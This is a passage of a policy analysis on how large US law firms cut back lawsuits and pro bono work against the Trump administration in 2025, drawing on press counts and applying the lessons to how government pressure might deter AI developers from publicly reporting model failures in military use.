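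#### Fewer lawsuits against the government

Reuters counted large law firms' cases by searching federal court records for their lawyers' email addresses. In *Nation's biggest law firms back off from challenging Trump policies*, the Washington Post separately counted challenges to Trump's executive orders. Both found a steep fall in the large firms' share.

| Cases against the government | Share in Trump's first term | Share in 2025 |
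| --- | --- | --- |
| Suits claiming that an agency acted unlawfully, top 50 firms (Reuters) | Almost 9% of 3,400 | About 3% of 865 |
| Immigration suits, top 100 firms (Reuters) | About 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Challenges to executive orders, large firms (Washington Post) | Roughly 75% | 15% |

The drop in the top 50 firms' share of suits overstates how far they withdrew. Reuters' percentages imply that these firms brought about 26 suits in roughly half a year, compared with about 38 in an average half-year of the first term. The number they brought therefore fell by about a third, while the total number of such suits doubled. Even so, one might have expected them to take on more cases as the work increased, as smaller firms did.

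The law firms that stayed out of the dispute are the most relevant to AI suppliers. Most large firms neither sued nor settled, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Is Standing Down When It Comes to Standing Up to Trump*. Its columnist guesses that some avoided cases against the government so as not to anger Trump. Goodwin Procter, which made no deal, took part in 15 suits against the first Trump administration, five of them in that administration's opening months. By late July 2025 it had filed none against the second. Goodwin declined to comment, so its reasons are unknown, but the change is consistent with threats against some firms deterring others.

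At least a dozen of the 33 nonprofits that answered questions from Reuters said law firms had already backed away from helping them. Reuters had sent the questions to more than 70 nonprofits, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer.

#### Help without a name on it

Some firms kept doing the work but hid their part in it. Vanessa Batters-Thompson, who runs an advocacy group in Washington, told Reuters that at least three firms would do research for the group only if she kept their help secret. She had reviewed at least 1,000 such agreements over 15 years and had never seen that condition before. Another source told Law360 that lawyers would still do research behind the scenes but hesitated to sign court filings and public reports that contradicted the administration (Law360's *BigLaw Shying Away From Some Pro Bono Work 'Out Of Fear'*).

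Law firms also edited their websites. Reuters found that 17 of the top 50 had revised their descriptions of free legal work to leave out contentious subjects such as immigration and racial justice. Forty-six had removed or altered references to diversity, but this is weaker evidence that firms feared the orders, because some of those changes may have been made before the orders and a federal agency was also investigating hiring at 20 large firms.

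The total amount of free legal work does not show any of this. Gibson Dunn (2026), which faced no order and made no deal, reported a record of more than 240,000 hours in 2025. Willkie (2026), one of the firms that settled, reported that significantly more of its lawyers did over 20 hours. A firm can work more hours for veterans and fewer for immigrants. Similarly, an AI developer could publish more safety research every year while dropping the parts about weapons, and a count of its publications would not show the change.

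#### Exceptions and motives

Some firms still challenged the government in court after settling. Milbank joined a lawsuit against Trump's tariffs, and Skadden sued on behalf of a Mexican woman refused a visa for crime victims. A Willkie partner represented two Virginia school boards in their appeals (Thomas and Scarcella). Perkins Coie and Jenner & Block, which had fought the orders, kept appearing in cases over immigration and transgender rights (KION).

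Law firms also faced pressure not to settle. According to Best Law Firms' *Trump's Campaign Against Big Law Isn't Over*, the Wall Street Journal reported that at least 11 large companies were moving work away from firms that had settled, though several of those firms still expected strong results for 2025.

None of the counts can prove why a particular firm turned down a case, but some internal documents may soon emerge. Knezevich (2026), in *White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals*, reported that a federal judge ordered the White House in November 2026 to hand over communications about the orders and the deals.

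#### From law firms to AI suppliers

The fall in lawsuits probably overstates how much a similar threat would reduce technical warnings, because an AI supplier that reports a fault in its model is helping its customer, while a law firm that sues the government is opposing it. The fall is a closer guide to how a threat would affect open criticism of the Pentagon, or court briefs such as the ones Google and Amazon did not file for Anthropic. The fact that some law firms helped in secret also suggests that a frightened supplier might keep warning officials in private after it had stopped warning the public.

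AI developers are in a stronger position than law firms because they are harder to replace. A client can move new work to another law firm within days, but the Pentagon missed its own deadlines for replacing Claude. However, there are only a few leading AI developers. If two or three of them stopped discussing how their models fail in military use, few outsiders would know enough to do so instead, whereas smaller law firms could take over some of the cases that large ones dropped.
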